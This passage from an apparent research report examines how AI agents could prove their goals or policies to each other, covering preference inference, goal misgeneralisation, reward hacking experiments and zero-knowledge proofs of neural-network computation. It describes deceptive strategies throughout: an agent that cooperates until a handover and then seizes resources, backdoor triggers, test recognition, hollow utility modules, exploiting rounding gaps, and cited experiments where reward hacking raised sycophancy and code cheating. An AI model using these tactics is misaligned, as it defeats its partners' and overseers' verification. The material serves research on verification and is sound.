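The partner could instead demand a proof that covers the third row. A taker can prove that its policy cooperates after the handover only by adopting such a policy, which means giving up its own best strategy. If the proof covers every relevant state and the agent can't change its policy later, the partner doesn't need to know what the agent wants. Two agents that only want to trade may therefore do better with proofs about policies than with proofs about objectives.

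A value merger is different because the successor doesn't keep the parents' policies. It pursues a mixture of their utility functions by its own methods, in situations neither parent has faced. So the parents need to know each other's utility functions, and proofs of how each behaved before the merger don't reveal them.

### Bad goals or bad planning?

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

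Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function. If an agent always cooperates, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- It wants nothing, and its planner always outputs "cooperate".
- It gets a point whenever it cooperates, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It loses a point whenever it cooperates, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

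When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations above is only a few symbols longer than that description, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

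Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior also doesn't distinguish its goals from their opposites. Negating both the true planner and the true reward function describes an agent that wants the opposite and always plans to get what it wants least. This agent acts exactly as the original does, and its description is barely longer. For example, an agent that wants its partner to live is about as simple as one that wants its partner dead but always chooses the actions least likely to bring that about.

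The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list. They also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than the silly ones, and support this with evidence about how irregular human biases are. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

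An observer can reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described by watching an optimal agent in many different environments. This won't distinguish the agent with two minus signs from the original, because both behave the same way in every environment. Yet people constantly attribute goals to each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable planning that they didn't get from observation alone. Two AIs with different origins might not share such assumptions.

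If the two agents behave identically everywhere, a trading partner has no reason to care which one it is dealing with. But a merger separates the utility function from its old planner. If the successor gets the reversed goals and a competent planner, it will pursue the opposite of what the parent's behaviour suggested. The same could happen without a merger if the agent fixed the fault in its own planning.

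Unlike a human, an AI agent may be able to prove what its planner is. In the modular design described earlier, the planner is public, so the partner doesn't have to guess how the agent's goals turn into actions.

### The dispute over separate utility functions

It is unclear whether highly capable agents will have a utility function that anyone can separate from the rest of the agent, as a commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post about AI coordination pointed out. Even if an advanced AI acts as though it were maximising a utility function, that function may be hard to formalise, for instance because it is somewhere inside a neural network.

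Dai replied that the AIs might not need to formalise it. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, then build a successor that optimises a weighted average of the two outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights.

He then considered whether the utility function might be so entangled with the rest of the network that the AI can't isolate it, with isolation getting harder as the AI gets smarter. He asked why there wouldn't then be other AIs that were nearly as intelligent but had separable utility functions. Those AIs could merge with each other, and better coordination would let them outcompete the entangled ones. In a later discussion he added that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit, stable values, because these make an agent harder to manipulate and less likely to drift.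 He thought this would favour AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, and considered that bad news.

The competition argument is plausible but partly circular. Separable agents gain an advantage only if they can merge safely, which requires each to check that the part another agent has isolated controls that agent's behaviour. If they can't check this, they accept a more restrictive design for little benefit. The entangled agents might also be far more capable, not just slightly more. Another commenter doubted that cooperation always gives a competitive advantage, since in evolution a creature often does best by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, but that mechanism also requires the agents to verify something about each other.

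Even a cleanly isolated part may not be safe to reuse. A network may score outcomes well enough for its original planner, but the successor's planner may be much better at searching for the highest-scoring outcome. If the network badly overrates some strange outcome that the old planner never evaluated, the new one is likely to find it.

The partner may also learn less from the isolated part than it seems. In the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, the reward function gives a point for whatever the policy does. An agent could present such a function as its utility module, with a simple and entirely public planner. Every proof about the module would be correct, but the module would only list the agent's actions in another form, so the partner would not learn from it which outcomes the agent wants.

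### What the module's terms refer to

Suppose an agent has a genuine utility module and proves that the module gives high scores to the partner's survival. The module's only inputs are numbers from the agent's *world model*, the part that turns observations into a description of the world.

For instance, the module might add 100 points whenever input number 417 is 1. When the two agents meet, the world model sets input 417 to 1 if the partner is running. After the agent later updates its world model, input 417 is 1 whenever any machine answers messages in the partner's style. The agent can then delete the partner, install an imitation that uses fewer resources, and keep its 100 points. The module hasn't changed, so the old commitment still opens to it correctly.

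The agent could also commit to its world model and prove that the module takes its inputs only from that model. This would prevent the change, but it would also stop the agent from learning anything that required a new world model. It still wouldn't show that input 417 ever tracked the partner's survival, because a proof about the code alone can't establish how a number inside the agent relates to the outside world.

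The partner might ask for a translator, a program that reads the world model and reports in agreed terms what the model represents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly about things its trainers can't observe. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. These two strategies give the same answers throughout training, but different ones when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

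Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that judges agents only by their behaviour, and does not favour any among equally capable ones, may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

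The proofs assume that the AI and its trainers model the world using the same variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer, because a question may be about something that corresponds to nothing in the AI's world model. Two agents with separate histories could easily have world models that differ in this way. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that inspect the AI's internals, but an agent that wants to hide its weights will be reluctant to let a partner use them.

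### From training reward to goal

Suppose an agent without a utility module could prove in zero knowledge that its developers trained it on a reward function R, which both sides consider harmless. (The next section discusses how practical such proofs are.) The partner would still have to infer that an agent trained on R pursues R.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a general result about this inference. Suppose a second goal requires the same behaviour as R in every training situation, but leads to very bad results by R's standard somewhere else. A training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the second goal. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The sharer and the taker have goals of this kind if training covers only the first two rows of the table.

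The result shows only that this can happen, but it has happened repeatedly in experiments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), simulated mice learned to find cheese in mazes. They did well in mazes where going to the cheese also meant going to the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, mice that did badly at finding it were still good at reaching the corner, although the experimenters had never rewarded them for that.

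Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what reinforcement learning agents come to want. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a new target. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

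The agents had fairly consistent preferences between two such objects, even though the training rewards didn't determine how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even when the second stage didn't reward them. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A proof of only an agent's most recent reward may therefore omit the source of some of its goals.

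Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it did well even on kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. This suggests that a proof of an agent's whole training history could tell us a lot about its preferences. But their agents were small networks in 64-square mazes, and nobody knows whether a similar model would work for an agent that can negotiate a merger.

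Language models can also learn something other than what their trainers meant to reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, but it learned to choose A by its position. Training also disconnected the model's written reasoning from how it chose answers, so its explanations were a poor guide to what it had learned.

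A bad habit can also spread to tasks that the training didn't cover. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit the scoring of coding tasks. Its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of cheating on code, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

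Both language-model experiments were designed to produce the problem, so the results don't show how often ordinary training causes it. But a partner can't assume that an untrusted agent had ordinary training. An agent's makers could choose a harmless-looking reward function and a set of training situations in which a quite different goal earns just as much reward. A proof that they used the agreed reward function would still be valid, so the partner would also need to know about the training situations.

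The makers of an honest agent could try to rule out the taker's goal by including handovers in its training and rewarding it for cooperating afterwards. These handovers would have to be simulated, because real partners won't hand over everything they own for practice. An agent that can recognise a simulation could earn full reward with a different goal, to share in simulated handovers and take everything in a real one.

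## What can be proved about a neural network's computation today, and at what cost?

An agent may try to prove how its committed policy acted, how its makers trained it, or how its utility module scores an outcome. If the agent is a neural network, each proof must cover the network's arithmetic. Cryptographers have built proof systems for this arithmetic, in a field called *zero-knowledge machine learning*.

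Most of its work concerns language models, which read and write *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In one *forward pass*, the model turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, sends them through a few dozen similar layers, and produces a score for every possible next token. The layers mostly multiply these numbers by matrices of weights, with a few non-linear steps between the multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

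### Proving one forward pass

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a recent design in detail. It uses the commitments and the sum-check protocol from earlier sections, which work on whole numbers modulo a prime p. A network's weights are decimals, so the prover multiplies each one by a public scale s and rounds down:

enc(x) = ⌊s·x⌋ mod p.

With s = 1,000, a weight of 0.3716 becomes 371, and −0.25 becomes p − 250. The prime p has 77 digits, so sums of products fit easily. Multiplying two scaled numbers gives a result scaled by s², so the prover has to divide by s and prove that the dropped remainder was smaller than s.

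The prover then commits to the weights, one matrix row at a time, with a longer version of the Pedersen commitment:

C = m₁G₁ + m₂G₂ + … + mₙGₙ + rH.

Here m₁ to mₙ are the numbers in the row and r is random. Without the last term, anyone who guessed a row's values could check the guess by computing the commitment. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds, but the prover can reuse the commitment in every later proof. The prover also commits to the numbers that pass between layers, which are new for each run.

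To check the matrix products, the verifier can't use Freivalds' method directly, because it can't see the matrices. The prover instead treats each matrix as a polynomial. Take the earlier example, in which A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, these polynomials give every entry:

A(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k, B(k, v) = 5 + 2k + v, C(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv.

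If C is the correct product, then for all u and v, including values other than 0 and 1,

C(u, v) = A(u, 0)·B(0, v) + A(u, 1)·B(1, v).

At u = 2 and v = 3, the left side is 100 and the right side is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the left side would be 106. The right side is a sum with one term for each column of A, so the parties can run the sum-check protocol on it. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, the protocol takes 12 rounds. The verifier then needs only one value of A and one of B, at random points, and the prover opens these against its commitments.

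Proving matrix products this way takes fairly little computation, because the prover's work grows with the number of entries in the matrices rather than the much larger number of multiplications. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, the products with weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59.

The non-linear steps are harder, since "replace negative numbers with zero" is awkward to write as a polynomial. Both sides therefore use a public table of allowed input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in its computation appears in the table. Suppose the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the network used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into a single number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22, and the network's pairs become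 −1, 22, 22. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and the prover shows that

1/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22) + 1/(3 + 22) = 1·1/(3 − 1) + 2·1/(3 + 22).

The left side has one term for each pair the network used. The right side has one term for each table entry the network used, multiplied by the number of uses. A false pair such as (−1, 1) would add 1/12 to the left side, and no table entry could balance it except by unlikely coincidence. The real protocol uses inverses modulo p instead of fractions. Both sides are sums, so sum-check works here too. The verifier has to build the table itself, because a prover that chose the table could choose what the network computes.

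The step that takes the longest to prove is *softmax*, which language models use to calculate how much each token should influence the others. It requires exponentials, and a table of every possible exponential would be enormous. Since exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−a)·exp(−b), the prover can split each number into digits, look up each digit in a small table and multiply the results. Even with this method, softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the proving time.

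Finally, the prover has to show that all these steps belong to the same run. Otherwise it could combine a true proof about layer 5 with a true proof about layer 6 from a different run. Liang and colleagues work backwards from the output. Proving a claim about one layer's output leaves two more claims to prove, one about the layer's weights and one about its input. The prover settles the claim about the weights by opening the commitment. The verifier checks that the claim about the input is the same one the prover then proves about the output of the layer below. This repeats until the remaining claim is about the original tokens, which both sides can see.

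Liang and colleagues calculate that a false claim has less than 1 chance in 2²⁰⁹ of passing the sum-checks and lookups. The commitments are a bigger risk. Like the g-and-h commitments, they bind only a prover that can't find certain hidden exponents, which makes the whole proof an argument.

### The proof covers a rounded copy

Developers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which is more precise than the integers used in the proof. The proof covers only a rounded integer copy of the model, and rounding errors can add up from layer to layer until the copy makes a different decision from the original.

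Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, measured how often this happens with reward models, which score answers, usually to help train a language model to give answers people prefer. For each of 12 combinations of model size and text length, they compared which answer the original and the integer copy scored higher in 200 pairs. The rankings differed on 1% to 6.5% of pairs, most often on long texts. For the largest model and longest texts, the copy's scores differed from the original's by 2.3 points on average.

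If an agent acts on its floating-point model but proves things about the integer copy, its partner has no guarantee about the decisions on which the two differ, and a dishonest agent could look for such decisions in advance. The safest solution is for the agent to act on the integer model itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. It calls it an open question whether integer formats can also keep models accurate in training.

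### Proofs of inference

Running a trained model is called *inference*. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. This claim was the easiest of those in the section on specifications.

The models whose computation can be proved have grown quickly. In 2021, zkCNN covered convolutional networks, which are mostly used to recognise images. By 2024, zkLLM could prove a forward pass of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A year later, zkGPT could prove a forward pass of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in 22 seconds on a server without a graphics processor.

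A model that writes 500 tokens runs 500 forward passes, and proving each one separately would repeat most of the work. Two systems from 2026, DeepProve and zkAgent, prove the computation for the whole text at once. They can do this because a single pass over a finished text gives the model's scores for the next token at every position.

The company Attestable recently claimed to prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, for a model more than twice the size. Attestable published the figure in a blog post without peer review, so it deserves more caution than the others.

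A partner should also check whether the proof connects the weights to the claim. Xia and colleagues found that in the version of zkLLM's code they tested, someone could change the weights and the verifier would still accept the proof, because the code didn't make that connection. They also describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one. The proof is valid and the network has the advertised number of weights, but most of them do nothing. An agent could use the same trick to exaggerate its abilities before negotiating its share of a merger.

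### Proofs of training

In the previous section, an agent proved that its developers had trained it on a harmless reward function. Such a proof must cover a long series of update steps. In each step, the network runs on some training data, a backward pass computes how each weight affected the result, and an optimiser adjusts the weights.

Kaizen (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA (2026) handles language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but only for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning in which most of the weights stay fixed and a small add-on changes. Proving a step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take one graphics processor two to four weeks. Another system, VFT, has reported times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors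 and can combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate.

None of these systems comes close to proving a language model's full training, which Liang and colleagues call impractical with current techniques. A proof of only the last few thousand training steps leaves out early training, which may still shape the agent's goals, as Brown and Young found. A proof of reinforcement learning would also have to cover the agent's actions during training, the situations it faced and the program that scored it.

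Some systems prove a narrower fact about training. For example, VeriDP proves that each training step limited the influence of any single example and added the promised amount of random noise. These measures protect the privacy of the people in the data. VeriDP works for networks with up to 11 million weights.

### Scores on questions chosen after the commitment

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of training proofs by examining only the finished model. Their protocol has four steps:

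1. An auditor chooses a way to score the model and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves that its score is v.

The order stops the trainer from adjusting the model to do well on the test. Only a forward pass over the test inputs has to be proved, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 512-token test, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed each kind of operation separately, on made-up numbers of the right size, and added up the times, so a complete proof might take longer.

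They call the score an "objective", but it is the auditor's measure of the model and shouldn't be confused with what an agent is trying to achieve. The standard choice is the *loss*, which is lower when the model finds a text more likely:

loss = −Σ log(probability the model gives to each next token).

A worried partner could describe a situation in which it has just handed over all its resources, then add a four-token answer that means "I will divide them equally". The loss on the answer is 0.42 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, and 9.21 if it gives each a probability of 0.1. The partner could test hundreds of such situations without seeing the weights.

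The proof certifies that the committed weights, run in the declared way on these inputs, get this score. It doesn't cover how the trainer produced the weights or what the model does with any other input. If the auditor draws 300 situations at random and the model passes every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of situations drawn in the same way. This estimates the error rate described earlier, but a model with a password backdoor would almost certainly pass, and so would one that recognised the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

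The agent under test takes a risk too, because its partner chooses the questions. A rival could fill the test with ransom demands of different sizes and work out from the scores which ones the agent gives in to. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor that follows the rules and tries to learn the weights only from the messages it receives. Their zero-knowledge guarantee hides everything except the score, but a well-chosen question can make the score reveal a lot. Two agents that distrust each other could reveal less by agreeing on a pool of questions in advance, drawing from it at random after the commitment, and proving only that the score is in the acceptable range.

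### Scores from a hidden reward model

A reward model is the closest thing in current practice to a written utility function, because it takes a description of something and returns a score. Liao and colleagues consider a company that sells such scores while keeping the model secret. Their example is a marketplace that pays workers according to how a reward model rates their answers. The company might use a cheaper model to save money, or reuse an old score for a new answer. Under their scheme, the company provides a proof with each score, which auditors can check without having the model.

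An ordinary proof of inference is not enough here because it may leave out which request the score was for. Liao and colleagues built a simple system of that kind for comparison and tried six substitutions, such as attaching a proof to another request or naming a different model. The simple system accepted all six, while their own system rejected them because its proof covers the request, committed weights, rounding rules and verifier version as well as the calculation.

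A complete proof took between 50 seconds (for a model with 1 billion weights and a text of 256 tokens) and 206 seconds (for 8 billion weights and 512 tokens). About three-quarters of this time went into connecting the calculation to the committed weights. An auditor could check each proof in about 2 to 5 seconds.

The proof shows that the committed reward model, in its integer form, gave this score to this request. Liao and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the reward model is fair, well trained or hard to exploit. The current version also has two gaps. The proof begins after the system has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't prove that those numbers represent the text in the request. An auditor who checks the weights also sees some values calculated from them, so the weights aren't completely hidden.

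An agent with a separate utility module could use a proof like this to show that the hidden module scores a particular description of "my partner survives" above a particular description of "my partner is destroyed". Rounding matters a lot here because the integer copies sometimes got comparisons wrong. The agent would still have to prove that its planner uses the module and that the module's inputs mean what the descriptions say.

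### Faster checks with a weaker guarantee

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking part of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The prover commits to every number the network produced, using a tree of hashes like the one described earlier. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from one output back to the input. At each layer, it checks that one number follows from the committed weights and the numbers that feed into it.

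On the same machine, with a language model of 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while this method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the run. Checking took 2.4 seconds with zkLLM and 12 milliseconds with this method, but this method's proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

The method is designed to catch a provider that runs a substantially different model and honestly reports that model's internal numbers. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on two very similar models, the base version of Llama 2 and the version its developers fine-tuned for chat. The models' internal numbers differed measurably on every path tested. The researchers also tried to forge records that would fit the committed weights but give a different output. None came close over about 3.5 million paths, though they acknowledge that a better attack may exist.

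The guarantee is much weaker against a prover that can invent any record. If the prover falsifies a single number in a layer of N numbers, checking one random path will reveal the error with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the verifier would have to check about 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of finding the error. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would contain more data than the model.

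This may be good enough for a customer who asks a cloud company thousands of questions, but not for two agents negotiating a merger. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because every check reveals some of the network's weights and internal numbers. An agent that answered many checks would gradually reveal its code.

### What a long run would cost

The table below shows the state of the field in 2026, with a few older systems for comparison. The figures come from different hardware, security levels and text lengths, so they show rough scale but can't be used to rank the systems. Most are the developers' own figures, collected by Xia and colleagues, who measured DeepProve's proof size and VeriLoRA's verification time themselves. Anchuri and colleagues measured zkLLM's verification time, and Kaizen's figures come from Liang and colleagues. A dash means none of these comparisons gives a figure.

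| System | What it proves | Model (weights) | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7 billion) | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | One forward pass | GPT-2 | 21.8 s | — | — | Server without GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole generated text | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 s per token | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s | Servers without GPU |
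| zkAgent (2026) | A whole generated text | GPT-2 | 0.30 s per token | — | — | Server without GPU |
| Attestable (2026, company's claim) | Inference | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | — | One H100 GPU |
| VRMaaS (2026) | A reward model's score, 512 tokens | 8 billion | 206 s | 56 kB payload | 4.1–5.1 s | One A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on an auditor's inputs, 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | One A100 GPU |
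| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s | — |
| VFT (2025) | One fine-tuning step | — | 17–31 s | — | Under 0.2 s | 2–4 GPUs |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | — | 12–47 s | One A100 GPU |
| Random path check (2026) | Consistency along one path | 7 billion | 0.006 s | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s | One RTX 3090 GPU |

Suppose an agent reads and writes a million tokens while negotiating and carrying out an agreement. At zkAgent's rate of 0.30 seconds per token, proving the whole run would take about three and a half days, but that rate is for GPT-2, which isn't capable enough to negotiate an agreement. At zkLLM's rate, the proof for a model with 13 billion weights would take about four and a half days on one processor. If Attestable's claim is accurate, the proof for its much larger model would take a little over five hours.

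These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the work needed to prove each token stays the same as the text gets longer. In standard language models, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a single text of a million tokens involves about 490 times as many comparisons as the same tokens cut into pieces of 2,048. Attention already takes more work to prove than any other part of the computation at 512 tokens. Cutting the run into pieces would limit this work, but the agent could then carry information from one piece to the next only by writing notes, which the proofs would also have to cover.

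A prover may run out of memory before it runs out of time. For a model with only 270 million weights, DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of a server's main memory on a 64-token text and 260 gigabytes on a 1,024-token text. The prover has to keep track of every intermediate number, and in many systems each one takes up about 256 bits, whereas AI chips usually work with 8 or 16.

Better engineering should speed up proving, though perhaps unevenly. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code that should have sped it up. Some did, but others slowed it down, and the total proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed 20 designs for hardware that speeds up zero-knowledge proofs. The designs' developers had tested only three of them on neural networks, and only on image networks.

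It takes less computation if the agent commits to each step as it runs and proves only the steps that its partner later picks at random. Suppose a run has 10,000 decisions and the partner picks 300. If the agent departed from its committed policy in 1% of the 10,000, the partner has a 95% chance of catching it. If the agent departed only once, to seize its partner's resources, the chance is 3%, and the partner could catch it only after the seizure.

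The agents could also agree in advance which decisions matter most and require a proof before each of those takes effect. At zkLLM's speed, proving one decision that a model with 13 billion weights made from 2,048 tokens would take about 13 minutes, a short delay for a decision such as a merger. But the agents would have to identify the important decisions correctly, and an agent could do a lot of harm through small steps that neither thought worth proving.

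## Can a property of a whole policy be proved, and not only single outputs?

An agent that proves its decisions one at a time gives its partner no assurance about the next decision. Before handing over its resources, the partner would want a proof about the whole policy. The partner could test the committed policy on random inputs to estimate how often it misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent could prove from its weights that it doesn't misbehave on any input in a given region.

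### What random tests can show

Random testing fits the protocol of Liang and colleagues, in which the agent commits to its weights, the partner chooses the tests, and the agent proves its results. If the policy misbehaves on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A policy that misbehaves on a fraction ε = 0.001 of inputs like those in the tests has about a 5% chance of passing all n = 3,000 tests. A partner that sees 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the policy misbehaves on less than about 0.1% of such inputs. At 41 seconds per test, the fastest time Liang and colleagues reported, the proofs would take about 34 hours.

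Now suppose the policy defects on one input in a billion. It passes all 3,000 tests with probability 99.9997%. The partner would need 3 billion tests to have a 95% chance of finding the trigger, and proving the results would take about 3,900 years on one processor.

A trigger this rare still matters because anyone who knows it can send it on purpose, as with the password described earlier. The trigger could also be an event that is rare in the tests but certain to happen in the deal, such as the handover.

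Liang and colleagues' protocol can also prove the difference between a model's scores on two sets of inputs, which they suggest as a check for unfair treatment of a group. A partner could describe each situation twice, once with its weapons and once after handing them over, and use the protocol to check how much less likely the agent is to cooperate in the second version. A large difference would expose the taker described earlier, which cooperates only until the handover, but a small one is weaker evidence because the agent may recognise that the handovers aren't real.

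### Proving that no other program would do better

Even an honest agent sometimes can't offer a program that never fails. Suppose two agents need a program that sorts alarms about treaty violations into real and false ones, and only one of them has enough data and computing power to train it. The program it delivers misclassifies 15% of alarms. The other agent can confirm this figure by testing the program on a modest number of random alarms, but it can't tell whether 15% is excellent for a hard problem or the result of careless or dishonest work.

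Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, proposed *PAC verification* for cases like this. The name comes from a standard model of learning in which a result only has to be "probably approximately correct". Let H be the set of programs under consideration, and let L(h) be the probability that program h is wrong about a random case. The verifier should accept h only if

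L(h) ≤ (the lowest L of any program in H) + ε.

The verifier has to get this right with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. It can look at random cases of its own, but the aim is for it to need far fewer than training a program would take.

If both sides know that some program in H makes no mistakes, the verifier only has to test h on a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² and accept if h makes few mistakes. This number doesn't depend on H, but the number of cases needed to find a good program grows with the *VC dimension* d, a measure of how varied the programs in H are.

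If no program is perfect, the prover has to show that all the others make mistakes too. Suppose each alarm has a strength between 0 and 1, and H contains the rules that treat an alarm as real if its strength is above some threshold. The prover points out that 15% of all alarms are real but weaker than 0.4, while another 15% are false but stronger than 0.6. A rule that gets even one of the weak real alarms right has a threshold below 0.4, so it gets all the strong false alarms wrong. Every rule is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups by sampling a few random alarms.

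For rules made of d such thresholds side by side, the verifier needs roughly √d cases, while training takes at least about d. With d = 10,000, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, although the verifier has to tolerate a program up to about twice as bad as the best one. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the number of cases the verifier needs must grow at least in proportion to √d. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also found sets of programs for which verifying takes about as many cases as learning, so the saving is not always available.

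In another of their protocols, the prover can look up the right answer for any input, while the verifier has the right answers only for random inputs. The verifier asks the prover many questions, chosen so that it already knows some of the answers. The prover can't tell which ones, so it risks being caught whenever it lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends PAC verification to more kinds of functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that a simplified version of PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of identity testing, which checks whether random samples come from a stated distribution.

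PAC verification checks the quality of the trained program, which a proof of training does not. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a trainer can carry out every step correctly and still produce a bad program, for instance from skewed data. But in PAC verification the verifier receives the program, so hiding an agent's policy would require adding commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. L is also an average, so it can be excellent even for a program that fails on a rare trigger.

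### Bounding every output in a region

To rule out a trigger, the agent needs a *region certificate*, a proof that its policy behaves acceptably on every input within stated limits. A common way to get one is *bound propagation*, which calculates how large or small each neuron's value can become.

Take a policy with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons, which calculate

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

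Each neuron then replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The policy adds the two results, and the agent attacks if the total is above 3.5.

A crude bound comes from treating the neurons separately. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and the total is at most 4. This bound doesn't rule out an attack, but it is too loose because the neurons can't both output 2 on the same input. z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1.

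A better bound keeps track of the inputs. For every z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

total ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the agent does not attack on any of the infinitely many inputs. In a larger network, the same substitution runs backwards through the layers until only the inputs are left. Where a neuron lowers the output, the calculation uses a line below ReLU instead of one above it.

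The total in this example never exceeds 2. If the agent attacked only when the total was above 2.5, it would still never attack, but a bound of 3 wouldn't prove this. The prover can then divide the region into quarters, according to whether x₁ and x₂ are positive or negative. The lines fit more closely in each quarter and give bounds of 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1, which prove that the agent never attacks. In a large network, the number of pieces may grow exponentially, since questions of this kind are NP-hard in general.

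### Proving the bounds without revealing the weights

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving such bounds about hidden weights. PANDA uses CROWN, a bound-propagation algorithm that many current verifiers use. The prover runs CROWN privately, then commits to the weights and to all the bounds and lines it produced. As in proofs of a forward pass, the prover then proves the matrix arithmetic and looks up values in public tables.

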